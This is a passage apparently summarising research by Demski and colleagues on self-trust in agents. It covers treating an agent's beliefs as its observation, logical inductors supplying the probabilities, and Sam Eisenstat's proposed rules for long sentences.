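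Their formalism also has no explicit time. The agent's memory is part of its observation, and a modification affects only later choices because each decision problem is set up that way. To allow for an agent whose beliefs change as it thinks, they propose treating its full list of beliefs as its observation, with a logical inductor supplying the probabilities. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent shouldn't commit itself to acting on them. Another is that a sentence listing all of the inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules, with some further conditions, would lead to a more realistic theorem about trust.
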